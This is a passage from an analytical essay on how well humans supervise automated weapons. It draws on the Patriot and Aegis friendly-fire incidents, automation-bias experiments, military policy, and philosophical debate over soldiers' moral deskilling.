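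The operators may have counted the same evidence more than once, as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did with the AI's assessment. If the two batteries' radars could make the same error, their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's work on crew vigilance after the two losses, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that the supposed incoming missile was a false track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado loss, commanders had started keeping their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until somebody took a second look. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system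 fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The Patriot missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch. If Hawley is right, the officer made a mode error, much like the Asiana pilot who did not realise that his autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. The standby practice had added a human decision, but also a combination of settings that the officer either did not know about or forgot under pressure. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which he thought unwarranted. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

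### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The board's published summary names three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire losses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

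The board noted that with so many flights, even a tiny error rate could lead to tragedy. Suppose the system mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about 18% of its alarms would be false. That matches the actual share of US Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft, two out of 11. If there were 900 enemy missiles and still 41,000 flights, only about one alarm in 450 would be false. A crew could therefore be right to trust the screen in the second war but not in the first.

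The Tornado is a starker case because it was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that US crews fired at. Of the other 10 engagements, nine were against real ballistic missiles and one was against the F/A-18, which was mistaken for a ballistic missile. Crews could therefore learn little from the system's good record against ballistic missiles about how far to trust the symbol for an anti-radiation missile.

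The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended fixing the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem, which even highly skilled crews could not have solved.

### Crews who monitored without understanding

Hawley's account is valuable because he worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and saw how its crews came to depend on it. The system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it would have little friendly traffic to misidentify. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable there. The Army at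 first instructed crews not to use it.

Ballistic missiles changed that, because they leave too little time for people to manage each step. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came home overconfident. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, however, reports that computers directed the Patriots' responses early in the war, with soldiers having no part in the decision to fire, and that units later switched to manual engagement so that operators could decide. Some soldiers had therefore learned to doubt the system in 1991, but the Army evidently did not keep that lesson in its training.

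After the losses of 2003, the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley's team concluded that boredom was only part of the problem. Crews had trained on set drills, which they passed by carrying out the steps correctly, and had little practice with ambiguous cases. Many did not understand how the computer reached its classifications, so even an attentive operator might not have known what to check. Hawley concluded that a supervised system is fully automatic in practice if its crew is badly trained.

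Hawley's account is expert testimony without test scores. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he had an interest in showing that he was right. He also knew the outcome when he traced its causes. But other investigators reached similar conclusions about training. The Ministry of Defence published the British board's findings in May 2004, five months before Hawley's team delivered its first report.

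Hawley's account is better evidence of never-skilling than of deskilling. The Army assigned less experienced soldiers to supervise the system and trained them for less time, so many never acquired the judgment the job required. Hawley also warns that operators removed from direct control may lose proficiency, but his example is airline pilots. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, claims that supervisors' skills atrophy until they cannot meaningfully oversee the system. Its precedent is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982. Neither source measures the skills of weapon supervisors, and both rely on examples from the civilian fields whose relevance is in question.

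### What the Army changed

After the second loss, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further errors in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, but no more missiles came after the order.

Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly agree before the system fires. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes it as a replacement for keeping launchers on standby. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions, and instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications.

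His team also ran a demonstration with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. It combined stand-alone training equipment with new lessons and expert instructors, and the soldiers repeatedly practiced the skills they needed to improve. Hawley reports that the training worked well and that the soldiers responded well to it, but he gives no scores and mentions no comparison group. The Army let units acquire the equipment but mostly did not adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important.

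Hawley also blamed the Army's habit of moving people between jobs before they become proficient. He wrote that by 2017 courses were still not substantially longer, and that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Some years earlier, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had found that the Patriot needed more operator expertise than Army training standards provided. That finding supports Hawley on training, but a shortage of expertise does not show that operators had lost skills they once had.

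### The Navy's version of the same problem

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships with similar automation. It can leave identification and firing to the crew, propose targets, or fire by itself unless someone intervenes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the two systems to examine how an organisation's rules affect people's reliance on a machine. It contrasts the Army, which tended to rely on the machine, with the Navy, which tended to rely on its crews.

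| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default, in guidance from 2002 | A preference for decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a contact | Crews tended to accept the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, even in automatic modes |
| Training before the accidents of 2003 | Set drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warns that IFF may be faulty and calls training never-ending |
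| Friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | Two coalition jets in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 and a US jet in 2024 |

The contrast is plausible, but Kahn and colleagues drew it from documents and accident histories and did not compare how Army and Navy crews perform on the same contacts. The services also differ in more than doctrine, since a cruiser has a larger crew and better communications than an isolated battery. And the Navy's manual calls for less scepticism in an emergency than the comparison suggests. If time is short and a contact does not answer the IFF challenge correctly, sailors are instructed to assume that it is an enemy. A crew following that rule might have fired at the Tornado too.

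The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Its Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, misread it and reported a military aircraft descending. More trust in the computer would have helped. Ding (2024) argues that software development choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to both this disaster and the Patriot losses, though he accepts that human error played a part. If he is right, better operator training would help less, because the system might still present information in a way that makes mistakes likely.

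A more recent case tests the CSET comparison. In December 2024, a month after the report appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The ship's screens had shown the jets as "unknown", and the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The mistake closely resembles the one over Kuwait, although Navy doctrine gives people a larger part in identifying contacts.

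The U.S. Navy blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier's group, and a lack of cohesion in the group. It also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", as quoted by Janes, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and The Aviationist reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis afterwards. The case suggests that sailors need practice with the ships and aircraft they will work beside, but it cannot show how much more practice would have helped, because the equipment was also faulty.

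### Experiments on advice and attention

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the CSET report, published the largest experiment on AI advice in a national security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task, some with advice from an AI or a human. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

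If the pattern held for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course would. But the participants were members of the public, without military training or responsibility for a real weapon. Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than teaching some of them more, so the result cannot show what training does. The experiment also took place at one point in time, so it cannot show whether years of advice change people's own judgment.

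Studies of drone supervision deal with attention. In an experiment that Mary Cummings and colleagues published in 2013, people spent four hours supervising several simulated uncrewed vehicles, which needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The best performer mostly paid attention, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He periodically switched his attention back to the task, often enough to give input when it was needed.

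Airline pilots did something similar when they let their minds wander while waiting for a controller's instructions. This suggests that employers should teach people when to look as well as telling them to look more. A Patriot crew can rely less on this strategy because a threat can appear at any time and leave them one minute to act. The simulation covered only one session, so it does not show whether months of boredom make a supervisor worse at judging what she sees.

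### What the rules require of operators

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required the armed services to establish training and review it periodically, so that operators understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. It set no minimum hours or frequency of practice, and did not require tests of operators' judgment with the automation off.

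Britain's policy is similarly general. Its 2022 statement on AI in defence required the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their output, and required systems to be designed to enable that understanding. The statement left the armed forces to decide how much understanding is enough.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that both the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and a draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons refer to automation bias. The declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias but is not legally binding.

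Hawley's experience is a reason to doubt that general requirements are enough. Airlines have to test each pilot every year, but the Patriot had long operated under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He writes that officials would consider the rule satisfied with little more than a "warm body" at the controls.

### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have tested weapon supervisors' judgment before they began supervising an automated system and again after months or years of doing so. No published experiment seems to have given serving personnel AI target recommendations and then tracked changes in their unaided judgment. Armed forces may hold unreleased results. For example, the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified.

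The retention experiments with a command-and-control simulation and with drone teams are the closest to direct evidence on weapon supervisors. But their participants stopped doing the task for an interval, whereas a weapon supervisor keeps working while a machine does part of the task. Neither experiment had a group that supervised automation during that interval.

A direct test would be practical because Patriot units already have simulators. Researchers could show soldiers recorded radar contacts without the computer's classification, ask them to identify each one, and repeat the test a year later with different contacts of equal difficulty. A similar group that spent the year identifying contacts by hand would show how much of any change was due to supervising the automation. The researchers would need about 200 judgments per group at each test, or ten from each of 20 soldiers, to have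 an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% correct, and somewhat more because soldiers differ in ability. They would also need to show soldiers contacts that the computer had misclassified, with the wrong labels, to find out whether those who can identify an aircraft unaided still do so when it is labeled a missile.

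## How far do the cockpit and the clinic resemble the supervision of lethal weapons?

Because nobody has published a before-and-after test of weapon supervisors, any prediction about them has to rely on evidence from pilots and doctors. How well that evidence applies depends partly on what the supervisor does. An air-defence crew rarely has to decide whether to fire, has very little time when it does, and usually finds out what it hit. An officer who approves strikes proposed by a computer may make many such decisions a day and never learn who was killed.

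### Feedback and the number of real cases

The closest military equivalent of an endoscopist's laboratory report is battle-damage assessment, an armed force's estimate of what a strike achieved. Aerial images can show that a building has collapsed, but they rarely show who was inside.

Feedback is worse still when the attackers do not know who their targets are. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) describes American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone operators attacked men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. If nobody identifies the dead, the operators cannot learn whether the pattern was reliable. It is worse if analysts count the dead as fighters because they fitted the pattern, since the operators then get false confirmation.

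An air-defence crew gets more trustworthy feedback, because people notice when a missile lands or a friendly aircraft fails to return. But it gets very little. The comparison below is illustrative and rests on these assumptions:

- An endoscopist does 300 colonoscopies a year and sends growths to the laboratory after 40% of them.
- A screening radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and recalls 3% of the women. The cancer rates are those of the comparison group in the Swedish MASAI trial, 5.0 per 1,000 at screening and 1.76 per 1,000 between screening rounds, and her hospital tells her about both.
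- In a year of war, air-defence crews fire as often as US Patriot crews did in Iraq in 2003, which was 11 times. Forty batteries with three crews each share those engagements.
- In the simulator, a crew has 40 weekly sessions with ten doubtful contacts in each.

| | Decisions a year | Outcomes confirmed a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist | 300 | about 120 | Weeks |
| Screening radiologist | 5,000 | about 160 | Weeks, or a year or two for missed cancers |
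| Air-defence crew, peacetime | No real engagements | 0 | None to wait for |
| Air-defence crew, year of war | 0.09 engagements | 0.09 | Minutes to days |
| Air-defence crew, simulator | 400 | 400 | None |

On these assumptions, a crew would fire at a real target about once in 11 years of such fighting. It would also decide many times not to fire at friendly aircraft, but the computer identifies nearly all of those correctly, so the crew would mostly learn that the computer is right.

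Doctors get feedback on only some of their decisions. Radiologists learn the outcome of about 3% of theirs, and endoscopists seldom hear about growths they miss. Endoscopists in the Polish clinics received regular laboratory reports, but working with AI may still have reduced their detection rates. Weapon supervisors get much less feedback, so they are even less likely to notice that they are getting worse.

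Armed forces could fix this in the simulator, where an instructor knows what every contact really is and can tell the crew about its misses as well as its hits. Four hundred scored judgments would also be enough to reveal a substantial decline from one half of the year to the next. But someone has to guess in advance what a deceptive contact will look like.

Officers who approve strikes may handle many cases and still get little practice at judging them. Güneysu quotes a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source told Abraham that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace an officer could approve 180 targets an hour and practise little except checking the target's sex. This is one person's testimony, but it illustrates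 why the number of decisions is a poor measure of how much judgment people exercise.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy can learn which aircraft or vehicles a computer misidentifies and imitate them, whereas adenomas do not adapt to look like healthy tissue. A weapon supervisor's knowledge can therefore go out of date even if she forgets nothing. A soldier who learned to spot last year's decoys may have to start again, while a pilot can still use what he learned 20 years ago about recognising a stall.

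The enemy also influences when the machine fails. In the invented radiologist example, breakdowns happened at random, but an enemy who has found a weakness will probably wait to exploit it in an attack that matters. The supervisor's unassisted skill therefore matters more than one would expect from the machine's average reliability.

An enemy's adaptation could help keep supervisors alert. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. A crew in a long war may see its system fooled often enough to stay suspicious of it. In peacetime no enemy is trying to fool the system, so it will seem as steady as an autopilot.

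### Time to decide

An endoscopist can stop the camera and look again, and a radiologist can ask a colleague. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Vallor cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that several existing systems gave operators only a fraction of a second to veto an attack. She also expects armed forces to put one person in charge of dozens or hundreds of drones or robots. If a supervisor had 100 drones and each needed approval every half hour, she would get 200 requests an hour and have 18 seconds for each, with no breaks.

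With so little time, a supervisor will probably follow a machine's mistakes more often than doctors did in experiments. If she has half a second to decide, keeping her skill makes no difference to that attack, but losing it matters later, when a slower decision needs judgment that her daily work never exercised. Armed forces plan many strikes hours or days ahead, and the evidence from doctors applies more closely to those.

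### Whether supervisors ever did the task by hand

Casner's 747 pilots and the Polish endoscopists had all learned to work without the automation. Most of the evidence on decay therefore concerns people who once had the skill, but many weapon supervisors never had it. Nobody steers an interceptor into a ballistic missile by hand, so a Patriot operator cannot lose that skill. Her job is closer to the new work that pilots took on with the flight computer. Identifying aircraft on a radar screen predates the automation, but a crew may never learn to do it well if the computer always supplies the answer.

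Studies of never-skilling are more relevant to these crews than studies of decay, but they are weaker evidence because most of them tested students in short lessons. Officers who approve strikes differ because some of them still remember choosing targets without a computer. The new systems will benefit from their skills until they retire, as the first automated chemical plants benefited from operators who had run plants by hand.

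In some respects, soldiers can practise manual work more easily than pilots can. In peacetime an air-defence crew could hide the computer's labels, identify ordinary air traffic by hand and then check its answers against flight plans. With the launchers switched off, nobody would be in danger, whereas a pilot who practises hand-flying usually has passengers on board. Ordinary traffic contains no missiles, though, so the crew would still need a simulator to practise on threats. The crew also could not switch the automation off during a missile attack.

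### Who investigates mistakes

We know a lot about the mode errors at Strasbourg and San Francisco because investigators outside the airlines examined the flight recorders and published what they found. Armed forces, however, largely investigate themselves. Britain published its findings on the Tornado, but the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and accounts of the F/A-18 loss still conflict. Güneysu adds that autonomous systems may be so opaque that a court could not establish what an operator knew.

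Weak investigation makes a supervisor's loss of skill harder to discover and slower to correct, though it does not cause the loss. Medicine has little advantage over the armed forces in investigating errors, because no agency investigates each missed adenoma. The Polish decline came to light because hospitals let researchers compare their records. Armed forces could let researchers compare simulator scores, even if they kept combat records secret.

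### Time to train

Some differences favour the military. In peacetime, training is a large part of a soldier's job, while an airline has to take pilots off paying flights to train them, and a hospital has to take doctors away from patients. Exercises let crews practise beside the units they would fight with, something the *Gettysburg*'s crew had done too little. Units commonly follow an exercise with an after-action review of what they meant to do, what happened and why, whereas endoscopists rarely get anything comparable.

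A unit that used these advantages well could keep its skills better than the civilian evidence predicts. But Patriot crews had the same opportunities and, by Hawley's account, used them for set drills. An after-action review of a drill in which every contact is obvious teaches a crew little about ambiguous ones.

### Does judgment about harm have a right answer?

Most tests of pilots and doctors have a right answer, or at least one that a panel of experts can supply. Identifying whether an aircraft is friendly also has a right answer. Deciding whether to attack may not, because the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no laboratory test can show whether an officer weighed the two correctly.

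Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has suggested programming a weapon not to risk more than a certain number of civilian lives. The theologian Nigel Biggar, in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), replies that no fixed number could make an attack proportionate, because the acceptable risk depends on the importance of the objective, whether the attackers could feasibly use a safer method, and the political consequences of civilian deaths.

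Even a correct legal classification may not settle what to do. Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* (2023) retells an incident from Scharre's service in Afghanistan in 2004. A girl of five or six pretended to herd goats while she scouted his sniper team's position for the Taliban. Scharre writes that the laws of war technically made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. A test that scored only legal status would have counted their restraint as an error.

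Researchers could still measure part of this judgment. An officer who decides whether harm would be excessive has to estimate how many civilians are in a building and what the attack would achieve, then weigh one against the other. The number of civilians has a right answer, even if armed forces seldom learn it. Researchers could test the weighing for consistency instead. Suppose officers approve 40% of a set of attacks on their own and 70% of similar attacks when a machine recommends them. That would show that the recommendation had changed their threshold, though not which figure was right. Researchers could also raise the expected number of civilian deaths in an attack from two to 20. An officer who approves both versions equally often is probably no longer weighing the harm.

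### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's account of virtue and holds that people acquire moral skill by practice, as they do other skills. A person becomes honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from somebody who is already honest, until she can judge whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers learn restraint the same way, by making decisions about force, and they lose that practice if machines take over the decisions.

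Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, the roboticist Ron Arkin's prediction that machines will one day make fewer moral errors than soldiers. She thinks human moral skill would still be worth keeping for its own sake, as many people value craftsmanship even when a factory can make the same object. She also thinks ideals such as honour and compassion distinguish soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, restrain soldiers from harming civilians and allow society to welcome them home.

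Vallor argues that keeping a person "on the loop", able to veto the machine, does not remove this risk. Supervisors may have too little time and too many systems to watch, and people tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own. Vallor also asks how supervisors would become qualified to overrule the machine. They would need expertise in making such decisions, which people get only by making them repeatedly while experts correct their mistakes. Once machines make the decisions, supervisors have nowhere to learn. In a 2015 article that Hovd quotes, Vallor repeats the argument and adds that neither a classroom nor a simulator can teach military virtue, because success and failure have lifelong moral consequences only in war.

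Her point about expertise is consistent with Bainbridge's reasoning about plant operators and with the difficulty Casner's pilots had when they lost their flight computer. Her doubts about simulators are harder to test. Simulator practice restores flying skill well, but errors in a simulator kill nobody, so we can learn little from that result about moral seriousness.

Vallor calls it an empirical question whether a technology deskills people in a particular setting, and notes that computers have freed many workers for more demanding tasks. She would limit automated methods to situations where people consistently judge very badly, and leave other decisions to soldiers. She adds that AI might even improve soldiers' moral skills, by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or by giving them feedback on how well their decisions match the standards of their profession.

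Something similar worked when medical students learned a diagnostic cue from the skin-cancer program. Moral feedback is riskier, because whoever designs it decides what counts as restraint. If the designer is wrong, every soldier who uses the system may learn the same mistake.

### Hovd's reply

Hovd thinks Vallor has misidentified what is at risk. He says her argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. If military courage is ordinary courage in an unusual setting, decent people already have most of what they need. They have to learn how the new situation works, but not how to tell right from wrong.

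He gives two reasons for rejecting a separate military virtue. First, modern soldiers see so little combat that they could hardly form moral habits from it alone. Second, if only war taught people to judge the conduct of war, civilians could not properly oversee an army. The US Congress would be as unqualified to oversee its generals as Vallor's supervisor is to oversee weapons.

Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, in the My Lai massacre, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Thompson landed his helicopter between the troops and fleeing civilians. Hovd traces Thompson's courage to his upbringing, which included the scouts, the Episcopal church and a family in Georgia that denounced racism.

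One hero is weak evidence for this. Other soldiers at Son My had presumably also been to church or joined the scouts, and they took part or did nothing. Hovd's argument from the rarity of combat is stronger, and it fits the lesson from brain training that skills are largely tied to particular tasks. By analogy, a supervisor might still care about civilians after years of automation but lose the ability to recognise a wedding party in a drone's video. Hovd would then be right about character, and Vallor's worry would be narrower but still serious.

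Hovd thinks the loss is more likely to occur in institutions, particularly among senior leaders. He compares it to professional basketball, where several rule changes made players' old strengths less useful. Similarly, a technology can change what an army can do while its people stay the same. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, a legal adviser to the Obama administration, argued that drones did not in themselves violate the laws of war, and that America had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that Koh leaves out scale, because people who live for years beneath armed drones suffer a harm that a review of any single strike would miss.

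Suppose a reviewer approves each strike because she expects it to kill no more than one civilian. That standard permits up to ten expected deaths a year at ten strikes and up to 1,000 at 1,000 strikes, although every decision looks the same. No refresher course for operators would reveal this problem, so somebody has to be responsible for looking at the total.

This point is important, but it stretches the word "deskilling". A basketball player whose strengths matter less after a rule change has not lost any skill, and an army that has never had to judge the effects of constant surveillance cannot lose the ability to do so. Hovd describes a mismatch between old skills and a new task. He also does not measure how institutions' moral judgment changes. Still, the Patriot's history supports his emphasis on institutions, since the Army determined its crews' training, experience and time in the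 job.

### Is deskilling the right word?

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* (*Journal of Military Ethics*), Guha and Galliott go further and question whether the concept of moral de-skilling suits autonomous weapons at all. They argue that the debate confuses "the warrior" with "the soldier" and relies on a highly speculative idea of what autonomous weapons are. They still consider the underlying question critically important and call for a more careful approach to it.

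The loss of moral skill is speculative, since nobody has measured it. The weapons are less speculative, because the Patriot and Aegis have been able to fire automatically for decades. The concept of deskilling also changed meaning when it was applied to military ethics. As Hovd explains, Braverman used it to describe how workers lost control of production to managers and engineers. Historians can see that loss in how a factory divides up its work, but they have no such record of changes in a soldier's conscience.

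Biggar accepts that automation changes soldiers' skills, but he calls drone pilots "differently skilled, not de-skilled". He argues that because they sit far from danger, fear, pain and anger are less likely to distort their judgment, and that they gain prudence as they make more decisions. This is plausible for a pilot who picks out and watches each target, but it does not extend to a supervisor who spends 20 seconds approving a computer's choice. Biggar also assumes that experience teaches prudence, which depends on the pilot finding out when she was wrong.

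The essay *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* argues that automation has eventually created new fields for human expertise in the past, but that present technical, political and economic conditions may break that pattern. The Patriot fits this warning, because the Army responded to the system's apparent success by training crews less.

### Numb or burdened?

Two recent papers make nearly opposite predictions about supervisors' consciences. Güneysu calls moral deskilling a "tangible threat" and applies the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three conditions: authority relieves people of the need to choose, routine leaves them no occasion to stop and think, and they stop seeing the victims as individuals. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to create all three, with operators obeying a machine with a good record as they would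 a seasoned veteran, approving its targets as a matter of routine, and thinking of the dead as numbers.

Signature strikes hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings even though a pilot made the final decision and other people watched the video, sometimes from other places. An autonomous weapon may lack these safeguards, and Güneysu concludes that weapons with less human involvement will do worse. The strikes show that several human observers are not enough to prevent such errors, but they cannot show that the observers had lost any moral skill.

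The case of Gaza has the same weakness. Güneysu points to soldiers who mocked the dead and filmed demolitions, and to officers who approved computer-generated targets almost automatically, but does not show that these were the same people and has no baseline from before the systems arrived. Güneysu also mentions other causes, including permissive rules of engagement and the imbalance of power. According to Abraham's report, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them. If so, the officers' 20-second checks may be due more to their instructions than to any decline in their judgment. Güneysu concedes that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation came from AI.

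In reply to Guha and Galliott, Güneysu argues that deskilling is so well documented in civilian work that it would naturally occur in armed forces too. The studies of pilots and doctors do not support such a direct inference, because their results were mixed and none tested moral judgment.

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, expects some supervisors to feel too much responsibility. He warns of moral injury, the damage to a person's conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate their values. He argues people become "enmeshed" with the machines they work beside. Bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, mourned them when they were destroyed and occasionally risked their own lives to protect them. Alexander also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through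 no fault of his own. We would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no regret. A supervisor whose weapon kills civilians might feel the same regret.

Alexander's best evidence concerns drone crews. One study found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft, and a review of several others reported more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews, so distance evidently did not protect them. But drone crews choose their targets and watch them through powerful cameras, which a supervisor of autonomous weapons may not do. Alexander also describes his paper as a theoretical exploration. And guilt is not evidence of good judgment, because a supervisor could approve an attack carelessly and suffer for it afterwards.

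His findings do count against a prediction of general indifference. They also suggest that what supervisors see matters, because a camera that shows the victims gives an operator reason to hesitate and to feel regret. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) treats that burden as a rightful part of command. It holds that even a justified decision to kill leaves a moral remainder, and that leaders must not use AI as a substitute for conscience.

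Alexander recommends more ethics teaching, with dilemmas involving AI built into exercises. Kuennen (2023) proposes critical discussion and hands-on practice with AI in complex circumstances, beginning before officers are commissioned. Such training would give supervisors some of the practice that Vallor thinks they will lack. Neither Alexander nor Kuennen reports testing whether it improves decisions.

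### Which findings carry over

The findings about complacency apply well to air-defence crews, who almost never see a real attack and so have even less reason to check than pilots do. The findings about wrong advice also apply, since a supervisor with a minute or less is unlikely to resist a machine's error better than a radiologist does. Mode confusion has already killed someone, if Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right. Pilots also judged their own skill badly, and weapon supervisors, who seldom learn the results of their decisions, will probably do no better.

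The rates of skill decay found in aviation and medicine do not apply to weapon supervisors, because many supervisors have never done the task by hand and all of them keep working beside the machine. The benefits of refresher training probably do apply, at least for identifying contacts, because soldiers have time to practise and instructors can supply the right answers.

The aviation and medical studies are relevant to only part of a supervisor's decisions about civilian harm. They give reason to expect that she will accept a machine's estimate of the harm too readily, and that she may estimate poorly herself if she never has to do it. None of them measured whether a person's judgment of what harm is excessive changes after years of approving a machine's proposals.
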